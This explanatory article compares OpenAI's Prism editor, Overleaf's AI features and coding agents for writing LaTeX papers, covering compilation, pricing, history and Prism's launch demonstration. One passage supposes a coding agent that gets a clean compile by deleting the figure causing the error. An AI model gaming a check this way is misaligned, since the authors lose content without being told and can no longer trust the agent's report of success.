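# OpenAI's Prism, Overleaf and coding agents: three ways to build AI into research writing

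## Writing a paper in LaTeX, and two kinds of AI help

Prism is a free editor for scientific papers that runs in a web browser. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched it on 27 January 2026 and will close it on 1 January 2027. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026) that OpenAI will then delete the data in Prism. Users therefore have to export any project they want to keep, which they can still do in December 2026. OpenAI has also published a guide for moving to Codex, its coding agent. A coding agent is a language model (an AI system, trained on text, that writes and revises text and code on request) that carries out a task by reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the results.

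OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Prism* (2026), says that "In 2025, AI changed software development forever" and forecasts a comparable shift in science for 2026. Prism was one of three ways to use a language model when writing a paper. Researchers could also stay with Overleaf, the established browser editor, and use the AI features it added, or they could point a coding agent at the files on their own computer. The last option exists because many scientific papers, like much software, are stored as a folder of text files that a program turns into a finished product.

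### From source files to a PDF

The text files are in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which an author writes a paper as plain text with commands. LaTeX is common in mathematics, physics and computer science, but many researchers in biology and medicine write in Microsoft Word. Engadget therefore overstated in *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* that nearly all scientists use LaTeX.

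A Word user who wants a title picks a font and a size. In LaTeX the author only marks some words as the title, and a separate design file settles how titles look. The LaTeX Project's *An introduction to LaTeX* gives the reason for this division: authors who choose their own layouts waste time on them and produce a lot of badly designed documents. A very short paper might look like this:

```latex
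\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
\section{Falling bodies}
A stone dropped from rest falls a distance
\begin{equation} \label{eq:fall}
  d = \frac{1}{2} g t^2
\end{equation}
in time $t$. Galileo published the square law \cite{galileo1638}.
Equation \ref{eq:fall} ignores air resistance.
\bibliographystyle{plain}
\bibliography{refs}
\end{document}
```

The author never types the number of the equation. The `\label` command gives the equation a private name, `eq:fall`, and `\ref` asks for whatever number the equation with that name turns out to have. The citation works in a similar way. The word in braces after `\cite` is a key, and the key leads to an entry in a second file, here `refs.bib`, which holds the raw details of every work the author may want to cite:

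```bibtex
@book{galileo1638,
  author    = {Galileo Galilei},
  title     = {Two New Sciences},
  publisher = {Elzevir},
  address   = {Leiden},
  year      = {1638}
}
```

The author compiles the source by running a program that turns the LaTeX files into a PDF or reports the errors that prevent it. This usually takes several runs. On the first, the compiler numbers the equation and writes that number and the citation keys to an auxiliary file, but it can't yet fill in the references, so the PDF shows question marks instead. A helper program, BibTeX, then looks up the keys in `refs.bib` and formats the reference list, and two more runs of the compiler fill in the numbers. For people who compile on their own machines, Overleaf's *Cross referencing sections and equations* recommends latexmk, a tool that repeats the runs automatically. The finished page shows "Equation 1", a bracketed number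 after "square law", and a one-item list of references at the end. If the author later inserts another equation above this one, the next compile renumbers everything.

The drawback of this convenience is that a small mistake can stop the whole document from compiling. If you delete the brace after the 2 in the sample, the compiler treats the text that follows as part of the fraction and reports the error on a later line. One mistake often produces several error messages, so OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* advises users to read the first error in the compile log and to treat later ones as probable side effects. If a document never finishes compiling, the guide suggests disabling sections one after another until it does, then narrowing the search to a single line.

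Other mistakes don't stop the compiler from producing a PDF. If an author mistypes a label, the compiler issues a warning and prints question marks where the number should be. It also warns about a line that runs slightly into the margin, which OpenAI tells users they can typically ignore if the page looks acceptable. Authors learn to sort these messages with practice, but sorting them takes time away from the work on falling bodies.

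### Diagrams and co-authors

Diagrams are harder than text because the author describes a picture in words and sees it only after compiling. The usual way to draw one is TikZ, a set of LaTeX commands for the purpose. Mathematicians often need commutative diagrams, in which letters stand for objects, arrows stand for maps between them, and any two routes between the same letters give the same result. Here is a small triangle of that kind:

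```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}
  \node (A) at (0,2) {$A$};
  \node (B) at (3,2) {$B$};
  \node (C) at (3,0) {$C$};
  \draw[->] (A) -- (B) node[midway, above] {$f$};
  \draw[->] (B) -- (C) node[midway, right] {$g$};
  \draw[->] (A) -- (C) node[midway, below left] {$h$};
\end{tikzpicture}
```

The diagram takes a few seconds to draw on a whiteboard. In TikZ, the author has to choose coordinates for the three letters and decide which side of its arrow each of the three labels goes on. If the compiled figure shows a label on top of an arrow, the author has to change a word and compile again. A figure with twenty arrows takes much more work. The podcast interview that accompanied Prism's launch, Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), discusses this chore at some length, and one speaker calls it "an absolute nightmare".

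Working with co-authors adds other tasks. If four people each keep a copy of the folder and email it to one another, two of them will eventually edit the same section at the same time, and someone will have to combine the versions by hand. Each also needs a working LaTeX installation, and a paper that compiles on one machine can fail on another that lacks an add-on package. Programmers handle the merging with Git, software that records every version of a set of files and combines different people's changes. Git suits prose less well than code because it compares files line by line, and many authors keep a whole paragraph on one line. If two people each correct a word in that paragraph, they get a conflict to resolve.

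A browser editor avoids most of this by keeping one shared copy and running the compiler on the company's servers. OpenAI said at launch that Prism would reduce version conflicts and manual merging. Its later product page, *Prism*, said that the product "eliminates" them. That claim is defensible for merging files, but co-authors can still overwrite each other's sentences in a shared copy, and they still have to decide which version is better.

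### Moving text between tools

Even with one shared copy, a researcher writing a paper has several programs open. An editor holds the source, a compiler turns it into a PDF, and a PDF reader displays both the result and the other papers the researcher is drawing on. A reference manager such as Zotero stores the details of those papers and exports them as a `.bib` file. Since ChatGPT appeared, many researchers have kept a chat window open as well. OpenAI gives nearly the same list in its announcement and says that moving between the programs makes researchers lose context and focus, but gives no measurement of this.

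Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Product Helps You Do ‘Vibe Physics’ Like Travis Kalanick* objected that each of these tools is usually very good at its own task, which is why experts choose it. This is a good argument against replacing a good reference manager with a mediocre one. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the chat window separate, because the separation itself makes the chat window less useful.

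Suppose someone writing the sample paper copies its last sentence into ChatGPT and asks for two more sentences about air resistance, with a source. A language model's context is the text and files available to it when it answers, and here the only part of the paper in the context is that one sentence. The model doesn't have the equation, so the new text may use a symbol that already means something else in the paper. It doesn't have the bibliography file either, so it can write a `\cite` command but has to invent the key. After the passage is pasted back, the compiler will print a question mark there until someone adds a matching entry. Even an existing key may not identify its source without the `.bib` file. In an example from Research Workflow Guides, the key for a 1983 Springer book is `MR737190`, which doesn't indicate the author or the title.

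The author could upload the whole folder to the chat. That solves the problem until the next edit, when the chat's copy of the paper goes out of date.

Copying a chatbot's revisions back into the paper causes problems too. The chatbot often returns a whole paragraph, and the author has to compare it with the original to find out what changed. In a technical paper, the change that matters may be as small as "all" becoming "some" or a minus sign disappearing. Programmers have long handled this problem with the diff, a display that marks deleted and added text so that a person can accept or reject the proposed changes. In the demonstration for Latent Space, Prism showed the original text in red and its proposed replacement in green. It had also put the project's files into the model's context without the user having to upload them.

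Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, said in the same interview that software engineering had already been through this. Weil argued that copying code between ChatGPT and an editor would have made programmers somewhat faster, but that the larger gain came when companies built the model into the editor. Weil was launching a product at the time and gave no figures. Still, the argument fits the example of the copied paragraph, where most of the trouble arises because the model lacks context and the author cannot easily compare versions.

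### An assistant in the editor, and an agent

There are two quite different ways to do without the copying, and they divide the work differently between the person and the model.

One kind of AI help is an assistant inside the editor. The author asks for something, the model reads the project and proposes a change, and the author decides whether to keep it. For example, a missing brace can stop a paper from compiling. In Prism, as OpenAI describes it, the author clicks a red marker in the margin and asks for a fix, the assistant explains the fault and suggests an edit, and the author applies it and recompiles to see whether it worked. If another error appears, the author asks again, so a person is involved in every cycle. Programmers know this arrangement from AI code editors such as Cursor, in which a language model suggests or makes changes while a person edits the code.

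The other kind is an agent. The author gives it the whole task, "make this paper compile", and the model runs the compiler, reads the first error in the log, edits the file and compiles again, until it produces a PDF or stops without one. It may have repaired one brace or made forty changes in nine files. The author can still review the changes as a diff, but only all at once, after the agent has stopped.

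The difference hardly matters when fixing a single brace, but it matters a good deal when an author moves a long paper to another journal's template and sixty things break. Approving sixty small repairs one at a time is dull work that an agent can do unattended. This convenience also brings more risk, because an agent that aims only for a clean compile can get one by deleting the figure that causes the error. The compiler also doesn't check whether the content is correct. If the ½ in the sample equation becomes ⅓, the paper still compiles, with the physics wrong.

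When an assistant proposes edits, the writer may still not review them carefully. In the Latent Space demonstration, the presenter asked Prism to proofread the introduction of a colleague's paper on black holes, then accepted all the suggested edits at once, saying "YOLO". He was joking in a live demo, but a long list of suggestions can tempt people to accept them without reading each one.

The two kinds also overlap. The same language model can be used for both, an agent can ask permission before each command, and an editor can have an agent built into it. A workable test is whether the writer or the AI looks at the result of a change and decides on the next step.

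Press coverage of the launch compared Prism to both coding agents and the AI built into programming editors. Engadget named Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in its headline, and wrote that OpenAI hoped Prism would do for science what Claude Code and Codex had done for programming. Information Today's *OpenAI introduced Prism, a free, AI-native workspace for scientists* quotes a passage in which MIT Technology Review likened Prism to the chatbots inside popular programming editors and called the result vibe coding for science. (Vibe coding is programming by telling a model what one wants and accepting its code more or less unread.) Latent Space also compared Prism to an editor, titling its interview "Cursor for Scientists".

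When Prism launched in January 2026, it was more like an editor with AI help than a coding agent. Engadget's sentence describes the effect OpenAI hoped for more than how the program worked, which the demonstration shows better. The presenter uploaded a photograph of a commutative diagram on a whiteboard, and the model wrote the TikZ commands and placed them in the paper. The presenter then compiled the file, looked at the picture and began to ask for one corner to be moved. The model did the tedious work, but a person ran the compiler and judged the result. Other parts of the demonstration were more like using an agent, with several requests running in parallel and one producing six pages of lecture notes in a new file while the presenter did something else. In March 2026 OpenAI added Codex itself to Prism. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research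 automation* (2026), the company promised direct file access, persistent sessions and longer-running tasks, all features of a coding agent.

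## Overleaf, the established editor

Overleaf was more than a decade old when OpenAI launched Prism. According to Overleaf's *About us*, John Hammersley and John Lees-Miller created it in 2011 to make LaTeX easier to use and share. The company was first called WriteLaTeX, and it used the name "Overleaf" for an editor that typeset the manuscript as the author typed. WriteLaTeX had just over 100,000 registered users in July 2014, when it announced an investment from Digital Science, which makes software for researchers (*Digital Science invests in WriteLaTeX*, 2014). Overleaf is still part of Digital Science.

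In 2017 Overleaf merged with ShareLaTeX, another online LaTeX editor. Hammersley said in Research Information's *Overleaf and ShareLaTeX join forces to create community of two million* that ShareLaTeX's whole team, including its founders, was joining Overleaf. Overleaf reached ten million users in 2022, which Jamie (2022) announced on the company's blog in *Wow! Ten million users!* By mid-2025 it had 20 million.

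In November 2026 Overleaf reported over 30 million users from more than 6,800 institutions. These totals appear to count everyone who has registered, so the number who write in Overleaf in any one month must be much lower. The 6,800 institutions are places where users work or study, and most of them don't subscribe. Overleaf gave the same 6,800 figure when it had 19 million users, so it may also be out of date. Overleaf's list of institutions whose members may be eligible for premium features is a better guide to subscribers. It has about 265 names, a few of them single departments.

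### How the editor works

Overleaf stores and compiles each project on its own servers, so all the co-authors use the same LaTeX installation. Overleaf updates that installation once a year, most recently in August 2026. New versions of packages can produce new errors in old papers, so Overleaf's *TeX Live 2026 is now available* includes advice on what to check before switching a project to the update.

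Several people can edit the same file at once and see one another's changes as they happen. An author who loses the connection can keep typing for two minutes on the free plan or ten on a paid one, and Overleaf merges the changes when the connection returns. Co-authors can comment on a passage, and on paid plans they can also track changes, which works like a diff for human edits. A visual editor hides most LaTeX commands from co-authors who don't know them.

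Overleaf also keeps a history of each project, so authors can restore earlier versions. They can start a new paper from a template that already has a journal's layout. By June 2022 the site had 13,938 templates and examples.

On paid plans, authors can import references from Zotero, Mendeley and Papers, and keep a copy of the project's files in Dropbox. They can also use Git to edit a copy on their own computer and send the changes back to the shared project. This lets one author use a coding agent on the paper while the others work entirely in Overleaf.

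Overleaf publishes much of its code as the open-source Community Edition, which anyone can run on their own server. It also sells Server Pro, a version for organizations that want to keep their documents in-house. Whoever runs either version has to maintain the server.

### Plans, prices and limits

The table shows Overleaf's individual plans in December 2026, from its *Plans and pricing* and *Plan limits* pages. Prices are in US dollars before tax.

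| | Free | Student | Standard | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price by the month | $0 | $13 | $25 | $45 |
| Price by the year | $0 | $98 | $199 | $399 |
| People an owner can invite to each project | 1 | 10 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Longest compile | 10 seconds | 240 seconds | 240 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Version history | 24 hours | Full | Full | Full |
| Tracked changes, Git and reference managers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
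| AI uses per day | 5 | 5 | 10 | No fixed limit |
| AI assistant (chat) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four plans allow any number of projects. The owner's plan sets a project's limits for everyone working on it. If four people write a paper together and the owner has a free account, the owner can invite only one of the other three. If the owner has a Standard subscription, all four get the longer compile time and the full history on that paper, but the subscription doesn't cover projects the other three own. A group therefore needs only one paying member for each paper, which saves the group money but leaves Overleaf with fewer paying customers.

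In *Changes to the free compile timeout* (2025), Overleaf disclosed that fewer than 5% of its active users paid. It said it was reducing the free compile limit to 10 seconds because of the cost of storing and compiling everyone else's projects. An older Overleaf help page gave the limit as 20 seconds, and Overleaf had already made a similar change in 2023. The new limit applied to all free users from 8 September 2025, less than five months before Prism's launch.

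Overleaf said that 80% of free users would never hit the limit in a typical month. The other 20% are likely to have long documents or complicated figures. Compile time tends to grow with the document, so a thesis that compiles in eight seconds in March may need twelve by May, when the student is about to submit it. The student then has to simplify the document, pay, or move to another editor. Charging the people who use the most computing time is a reasonable way to fund the service, but the limit often interrupts them at a bad moment.

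The limit on collaborators caused irritation too. InfoQ (2026) quoted a researcher who preferred Prism because it offered unlimited projects and collaborators for free, and who called the AI integration "the least useful feature Prism offers." This is one person's comment, and it is partly mistaken, because Overleaf's free plan limits collaborators but not projects.

### AI features since 2024

Overleaf's AI features grew out of Writefull, another Digital Science product, which corrects academic English. In April 2024, Writefull added a menu inside Overleaf for paraphrasing, summarizing or changing the style of selected text, as NISO's *Information Industry News* (2024) reported. The same release gave authors easier access within the editor to TeXGPT, which writes LaTeX code, such as the code for a table, from a description in ordinary language.

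Writefull subscribers could later get explanations of LaTeX compile errors and accept suggested fixes, as Klebelsberg Library's *Writefull* (2025) announced on 9 May 2025. According to Overleaf's *AI features*, the tool, Error Assist, sends a language model the error message, the relevant lines of code and the names of the project's files.

On 24 June 2025 the company began selling these tools together as AI Assist, an optional add-on with a limited number of free uses. *Digital Science launches new cutting-edge AI writing tools for 20+ million Overleaf* (Ellis, 2025) presented it as a faster way to write in LaTeX. Overleaf had announced the shorter free compile limit eight days earlier, so heavy users now had two new reasons to pay. People who had already bought Writefull Premium or Error Assist received the whole package automatically, according to Overleaf's *AI Assist*.

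The next release was closer to what Prism would offer. On 10 December 2025 Digital Science opened a closed beta of a chat assistant and a citation reviewer. Ellis (2025), in *Digital Science invites Overleaf users to test next-gen AI capabilities*, said these tools take account of the document and its LaTeX structure. Digital Science's chief executive, Daniel Hook, said the company had been working towards this for some years and that the technology was only now good enough.

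The assistant has access to the cursor's position and can search the rest of the project, according to Overleaf's *AI assistant*. If someone writing the paper on falling bodies asks for two sentences about air resistance, it can look up which symbols the paper already uses and which works are in the bibliography file. To answer, the assistant sends content from the project to OpenAI, so this Overleaf feature depends on the company that launched a rival editor.

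The citation reviewer looks for claims that may need a reference and suggests papers from Dimensions, Digital Science's database of more than 160 million research documents. If the author picks one, Overleaf adds the citation and the bibliography entry. This should prevent invented references, but only when the author starts the scan with the reviewer's button. An author who types a similar request into the chat box normally gets an answer from the language model, which isn't checked against the database. Both options are in the same panel, so a user could easily confuse them. A real paper may still not support the sentence it is attached to, so the author has to read it.

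On 2 July 2026 Overleaf began including an AI allowance in every plan instead of selling AI separately. It also introduced Commons AI, a more expensive version of its campus subscription, Commons. Commons AI includes the chat assistant and has no fixed daily limit on AI use. Commons has no chat assistant and only the same small AI allowance as a free account.

Each error suggestion, chat exchange and use of a language tool counts as one use toward the daily limits. Free users get five uses a day, so if moving a paper to a new journal's template caused sixty errors, asking Error Assist about each one would take twelve days.

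Overleaf did not publicly present any of these changes as a response to Prism, and none of the ten posts on its *Blog* from 22 January to 23 November 2026 is about Prism. The assistant and the citation reviewer can't have been a response to the launch, since their beta opened nearly seven weeks before it. The July change could have been a response, but Overleaf (2026) attributed it to a survey in which 81.6% of respondents used AI in their research or studies and 60% used it for help with LaTeX.

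Overleaf may have been responding to Prism, even though it didn't name it, when it included AI in every plan. The change brought Overleaf's pricing somewhat closer to Prism's but didn't match Prism's free offer. As of December 2026, free Overleaf users still can't open the chat assistant or invite a second collaborator.

### Agents that other people added

Researchers outside the company began adding language models to Overleaf well before the chat assistant appeared. *OverleafCopilot* (2024) introduced a browser extension that connected the editor to online language models, provided ready-made prompts, and let users define their own agents. Its developers reported thousands of users.

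PaperDebugger, from a group mostly at the National University of Singapore, is a more elaborate Chrome extension. An author highlights a passage in Overleaf and asks for a critique or a rewrite. The extension sends the passage and the state of the project to a server, where one agent criticizes the text, another rewrites it and a third turns the rewrite into edits. The author sees the changes as a diff and can apply them with one click. To review a whole paper, a coordinating agent divides it into segments, gives them to several agents working in parallel and merges their comments. Other agents search for related papers and compare them with the draft.

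PaperDebugger has many agents, but it is mainly an assistant when judged by who reviews a change and decides what to do next. The agents pass work to one another before the author sees anything, but the author then decides on each edit. *PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a workflow that doesn't include compiling the paper and repairing it until it works.

Hou and colleagues also published usage figures for May 2025 to January 2026. The extension had 4,116 installs, 2,761 registered users and 732 users active in a 30-day period. Users had started 7,447 conversations, fewer than three per registered user, which is modest support for the claim of sustained use. They opened a diff 4,593 times, copied a suggestion 3,214 times and inserted an edit directly 2,697 times. The developers had built the tool to eliminate copying and pasting, yet users copied suggestions more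 often than they inserted them directly. The figures don't show why, but some users may have wanted only part of a suggestion or preferred to reword it first. Users also complained that the suggestions sounded like computer science writing and that performance dropped on long documents.

*PaperMentor* (2026) modified the Community Edition itself. The author chooses a language model and a target venue, can add one or more papers as examples to follow, and starts a review that takes one or two minutes. The system's comments then appear in Overleaf's own review panel, next to the passages they concern. Its developers wrote that this requires no change to researchers' existing workflow. The editor does look the same, but the system needs changes to the server's code, so someone whose papers are on Overleaf's public site would have to move them to a server that runs the modified version.

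A third approach is to work on a local copy of the project rather than on Overleaf's site. Lattice, a LaTeX editor for Macs, syncs projects with Overleaf and lets the author run Claude Code, Codex or another coding agent on them. It shows the agent's edits as diffs that the author can undo. The author uses their own subscription to the agent, and co-authors can keep working in the browser.

### Why users stay

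An author can move a paper's files from Overleaf to another editor within minutes, but persuading co-authors to switch is harder. Each would need an account on the new service and would have to learn its interface, usually for one paper, while their other papers stayed on Overleaf. An editor that is slightly better for one author may not be worth that trouble to the others.

Universities choose Overleaf for similar reasons. In a case study for the company, Jamie (2022) explained that the University of Manchester picked it partly because many of its postgraduate researchers already used it and much of the university's collaboration was with people elsewhere. Overleaf says Manchester then more than quadrupled the number of institutions it collaborates with. That figure is weak evidence that the software causes collaboration, because the count also rises when existing collaborators move from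 email to Overleaf.

A campus subscription also removes the main financial reason to leave Overleaf. Researchers covered by one already have longer compile times, full history and more collaborators without paying for them personally. Prism's free offer was worth most to people without a subscription. In a message forwarded by Li (2026), *UCR has now Overleaf Premium subscription*, a professor at the University of California, Riverside told colleagues on 2 February 2026, six days after Prism's launch, that the campus now had a premium subscription. The university had presumably arranged it before anyone there had seen Prism.

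These contracts come up for renewal. In March 2026, Harvard Library's *Overleaf* warned that the university's subscription ran only to 31 May and that it was still negotiating an extension. Harvard was on Overleaf's list of institutions in November, which suggests that it renewed. Libraries also teach LaTeX with Overleaf, partly because a one-hour class has no time to install software on everyone's laptop. Students who learn LaTeX in Overleaf are likely to start their first paper there.

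Journal templates are ordinary LaTeX files that work in other editors, so Overleaf's gallery mostly saves users the work of finding and uploading them. Templates are therefore a weaker reason to stay with Overleaf than they might seem.

Old projects do more to keep users on Overleaf. The source files are easy to export, but comments and the record of who changed what are stored in Overleaf, not in the LaTeX text. A research group may have years of papers there, whose passages and figures its members reuse in new ones. In November 2026 Overleaf announced a shared workspace for groups on the Pro plan, which keeps projects available to the whole group after their creator leaves.

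## Prism as launched in January 2026

Prism was a reworked version of Crixet, a LaTeX editor that OpenAI had bought. Crixet's founder, Victor Powell, left Meta about three years before Prism's launch to look for a project, and spent about a year and a half on Crixet. The company was founded in 2024 and based in Austin, Texas, according to *Crixet*, an entry in Preqin's database of companies and investments. The purchase price is not public.

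### Crixet before OpenAI

Crixet had an AI assistant called Chirp, but some early users came for the editor itself. In *Anyone experienced crixet.com?*, Mueller (2025) asked other LaTeX users about it after an Overleaf outage caused "serious troubles". A day later, Mueller had access to the test version and liked it. It supported the keyboard commands of Vim, a programmers' text editor, and its comments and collaboration seemed smoother than Overleaf's. Mueller also liked that users could turn the AI off completely. Mueller formed these first impressions before any co-author had joined.

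After the acquisition, vitalnodo wrote on the forum Hacker News that Crixet had compiled more complex documents than Overleaf's service allowed and had let people share projects without registering. Another user replied that they had never used the AI features but still considered Crixet a much better alternative to Overleaf.

Kevin Weil found Crixet through a Reddit post while looking for ways to build OpenAI's models into scientific work. He told Latent Space that editors for papers had hardly changed since graduate school. This was slightly unfair, since Writefull had added an AI writing menu to Overleaf in April 2024. Weil had trouble finding out who ran Crixet and assumed that the founder was deliberately staying hidden. Powell said the team worked on the product and neglected nearly everything else. Weil eventually messaged Powell on Twitter, which led to a phone call, a video call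 and a meeting in San Francisco.

OpenAI replaced Chirp with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version of its newest model at the time that works through a problem before answering. Engadget reported that OpenAI also stopped offering Crixet as a separate product. This upset former users who had kept Crixet's AI off, because they expected Prism not to let them do so. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Prism, a Free LaTeX-Native Workspace with Integrated GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the AI features as optional. The two accounts could both be right if users can ignore the assistant but not remove it.

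### Why compiling moved to a server

Crixet originally compiled papers in the user's browser using WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run programs written for an ordinary computer. Because the user's own machine did the work, the company didn't have to pay for servers to compile papers. Powell said in the launch interview that this had let the team develop the design and the AI features before spending heavily on infrastructure.

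Then they "hit a wall" because supporting all of LaTeX this way "would mean simulating an entire linux distribution", as Powell explained in a reply to vitalnodo. A LaTeX installation consists of several compilers, helper programs such as BibTeX, and thousands of add-on packages and fonts. Some packages also rely on other programs on the computer. To compile any paper a user might upload, Crixet would have had to make all of this work inside a browser tab.

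Powell gave three examples of what the team wanted to support: Beamer, a LaTeX package for making slides; LuaLaTeX, a compiler that can run small programs while it typesets a document; and mobile devices. The browser version didn't work on mobile devices because it needed more resources than they could provide. A server avoids these problems because it can run an ordinary LaTeX installation and send back the finished PDF. Powell said usage began to climb after the switch, but gave no numbers.

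The switch also gave Crixet the same expense that Overleaf has blamed for its 10-second limit on free compiles. One Hacker News user asked how Powell would manage the cost of compiling at scale. Another thought the cost would be trivial next to OpenAI's total spending on computing, but hesitated to use Prism because they doubted it would "still be around in a couple of years". OpenAI had announced by early November that Prism would close.

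### The argument about scattered tools

When it launched Prism, OpenAI argued that AI models had already begun to help with research in mathematics and biology, but that the everyday work around that research still depended on disconnected tools that "haven't fundamentally changed in decades." Researchers would therefore get less out of a better model if they had to leave their papers to use it. OpenAI called Prism its first step toward solving this problem.

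The table shows what Prism brought together.

| Task | Separate tools | Prism at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and compiling | An editor and a LaTeX installation | Both in the browser |
| Reading the result | A PDF reader | A preview beside the source |
| Finding and citing papers | A search site and a reference manager | Literature search by the model, and syncing with Zotero |
| Drawing diagrams | TikZ commands typed by hand | TikZ commands written by the model from a photograph |
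| Working with co-authors | Emailed files or Git | Simultaneous editing and comments |
| Asking a language model | ChatGPT in another window | GPT-5.2, with the project's files in its context |

Overleaf already had the editor, the compiler, the preview and simultaneous editing, and its paid plans included Zotero. Its own chat assistant was in a closed beta. The last row of the table, along with the literature search and the photographs, was therefore the part of OpenAI's argument that best distinguished Prism from what most Overleaf users had.

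Many papers depend on data analyzed with code, and at launch researchers had to do that analysis outside Prism. One of the podcast's hosts told Weil and Powell that combining Prism with a notebook (a document that holds code, its results and notes) "would be amazing". The host wanted the AI to run an analysis, plot the result and put the plot in the paper. Prism could run code and analyze data only from March, when OpenAI added Codex, according to Neowin (2026).

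Researchers who write in Word gained even less from Prism. A biologist who analyzes data in one program and writes in Word would have had to change how they wrote before Prism could reduce their switching between programs. TechInformed noted that other companies were also adding AI to existing work, but in different places. Microsoft was building Copilot into Word and Excel, and Google offered NotebookLM, which answers from sources the user selects.

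OpenAI called Prism "AI-native", its term for a tool designed around a language model rather than one with AI added later. The label fits loosely, since Crixet had included AI early on but was a complete editor without it, and the researcher whom InfoQ quoted as preferring Prism to Overleaf had little use for the AI.

### How a request became an edit

An author could start a project in Prism or upload an existing one as a folder or a ZIP file. The screen showed the LaTeX source on the left and the compiled paper on the right, with a box at the bottom for requests to the model.

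Suppose the author of the paper on falling bodies asked Prism to explain its last sentence a little more. Prism automatically put the project's files into GPT-5.2's context, so the model had the equation and its label, the symbols the paper already used, and the one entry in `refs.bib`. It then proposed a change to the source. As a diff, the change might look like this, with a minus sign before the old text and a plus sign before the new:

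```diff
- Equation \ref{eq:fall} ignores air resistance.
+ Equation \ref{eq:fall} ignores air resistance, which
+ grows as the stone speeds up.
```

Prism used red and green for the same purpose and offered two buttons, Keep and Undo. After keeping the edit, the author recompiled the paper to see how it looked. An optional setting let Prism compile automatically.

LaTeX suits this process because its source is plain text, which the model and the author can both edit directly. A Hacker News commenter argued that getting a model to produce LaTeX is much easier than integrating one with Word. Powell said that displaying diffs that span several lines got "pretty complicated" and that the team relied heavily on Monaco, a component for building code editors that is powerful but has almost no documentation.

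If the author asked for a source on air resistance, the model could also add an entry for it to `refs.bib`, a file that the chat window in the earlier example could not access. Prism could not guarantee that the source existed or supported the sentence, and Weil told reporters that scientists were still responsible for checking this.

An author could also ask a question without changing the paper, and keep several chats open at once. Prism could work on a figure in one chat and check a calculation in another while the author carried on writing.

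### The launch demonstration

Weil showed most of these features to Latent Space in a live demo of about eight minutes. He used a paper on black holes by Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had joined OpenAI.

Weil began by having Prism proofread the introduction, and accepted all the suggested edits without reading them out. Viewers of the demonstration could see that Prism was able to produce and apply edits, but not whether the edits improved the introduction.

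Weil next asked for a TikZ version of the whiteboard diagram. About three minutes later, after starting two other tasks, he compiled the paper and said the model had "nailed it". One of the hosts suggested checking the details. The corner marked C was in the wrong place, so Weil began typing a request to move it. The conversation then turned to the lecture notes, and nobody said whether the correction had worked.

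This was the only mistake that anyone identified, and it was minor because a slightly misaligned letter doesn't change what a commutative diagram means. An arrow pointing the wrong way would change the mathematical statement, and it can be harder to notice because the diagram may look tidy. An author would have to compare each arrow and label with the photograph, which still takes much less time than writing the TikZ commands.

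While the model worked on the diagram, Weil opened a second chat and asked it to check a symmetry in the paper. A symmetry of an equation is an operation that turns any solution into another solution. For example, sin x is a solution of f″ = −f, and so is its derivative, cos x. The derivative of every solution f is also a solution, because (f′)″ = (f″)′ = −f′, so taking the derivative is a symmetry of this equation.

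Lupsasca's paper had a much harder case. Weil asked the model in the chat to prove that an operator called H₊ is a symmetry of an equation for waves around a black hole, limited to waves that stay constant in time and are the same all the way around the black hole's axis. He told it not to edit the paper. The model confirmed the symmetry within about a minute.

The calculation was impressive for an editor, but it was a fairly safe choice for a live demonstration. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) recounts that Lupsasca had found hidden symmetries of an equation for how black holes respond to tides. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, then found the same symmetries in about 18 minutes with little guidance. If the paper on the screen reported that work, as seems likely, Weil was asking the model to confirm a result already known to be right. A paper with a wrong sign in the calculation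 would have been a better test, because an author who asks for a check mostly wants to know about mistakes.

For the last task, Weil asked for notes for a 30-minute lecture on Riemannian curvature, the mathematics that general relativity uses to describe curved space and time. In about a minute and a half, the model wrote six pages of notes in a new file, including some examples that Weil said it could solve on request. (The podcast's written summary mentions thirty pages, apparently a mix-up with the lecture's length in minutes.) Weil scrolled through the notes and thought they looked reasonable. Someone preparing to teach from them would need to read them properly, but correcting a draft is usually quicker than starting from nothing.

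In a separate demonstration for journalists, an OpenAI employee had the model find papers related to a draft, work them into the text and write the bibliography, according to Engadget. The employee also generated a lesson plan for a graduate course on general relativity and a set of problems for its students.

Weil mentioned other uses but didn't demonstrate them, such as expanding an outline into a full proof and checking that every reference in a paper is real. The results are harder to judge than a diagram because the author can't see at a glance whether they are correct.

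### OpenAI's figures for scientific use

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Debuts New Tool for Scientists in Push for AI Discovery* (2026) described the launch as part of a wider attempt to present ChatGPT as an aid to science. OpenAI published usage figures that month to support the idea. Nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT, in almost 8.4 million messages. Weekly messages on those subjects had risen by about 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million.

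OpenAI based the message counts on a random sample of anonymized conversations. It counted a message as advanced if it was research-oriented and answering it well would require graduate-level or research-level expertise. This is a sensible way to filter out homework, but the total can include engineers and students as well as working scientists because the method doesn't check who sent each message. OpenAI also cited an estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, which would be roughly eight million people. If all 1.3 million users were scientists, they would be about one in six of that group, so the true share is probably lower.

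The figures work out to between six and seven advanced messages per user each week. That suggests regular use, though it averages only about one message per working day.

OpenAI's figures on scientists' ChatGPT conversations are weaker evidence that scientists wanted a new editor. OpenAI named coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review as typical research tasks in these conversations. The same users sent messages about coding nearly 12 times as often as typical ChatGPT users. Prism could help with the mathematics and the literature, but at launch it couldn't run an analysis. On this evidence, many of the people OpenAI counted had more use for a coding agent than for a LaTeX editor.

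Some researchers also wanted help with writing. Lupsasca told OpenAI that professors often end up copy editing for their collaborators, especially those writing in a second language, and that ChatGPT saved substantial time on this. The account is useful as a description of the problem, but Lupsasca now works for OpenAI.

### The terms of the offer

Prism was free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI set no limit on projects or collaborators, and InfoQ reported no limit on compile time either. A research group whose thesis or long paper exceeded Overleaf's free limits could therefore move it to Prism without paying.

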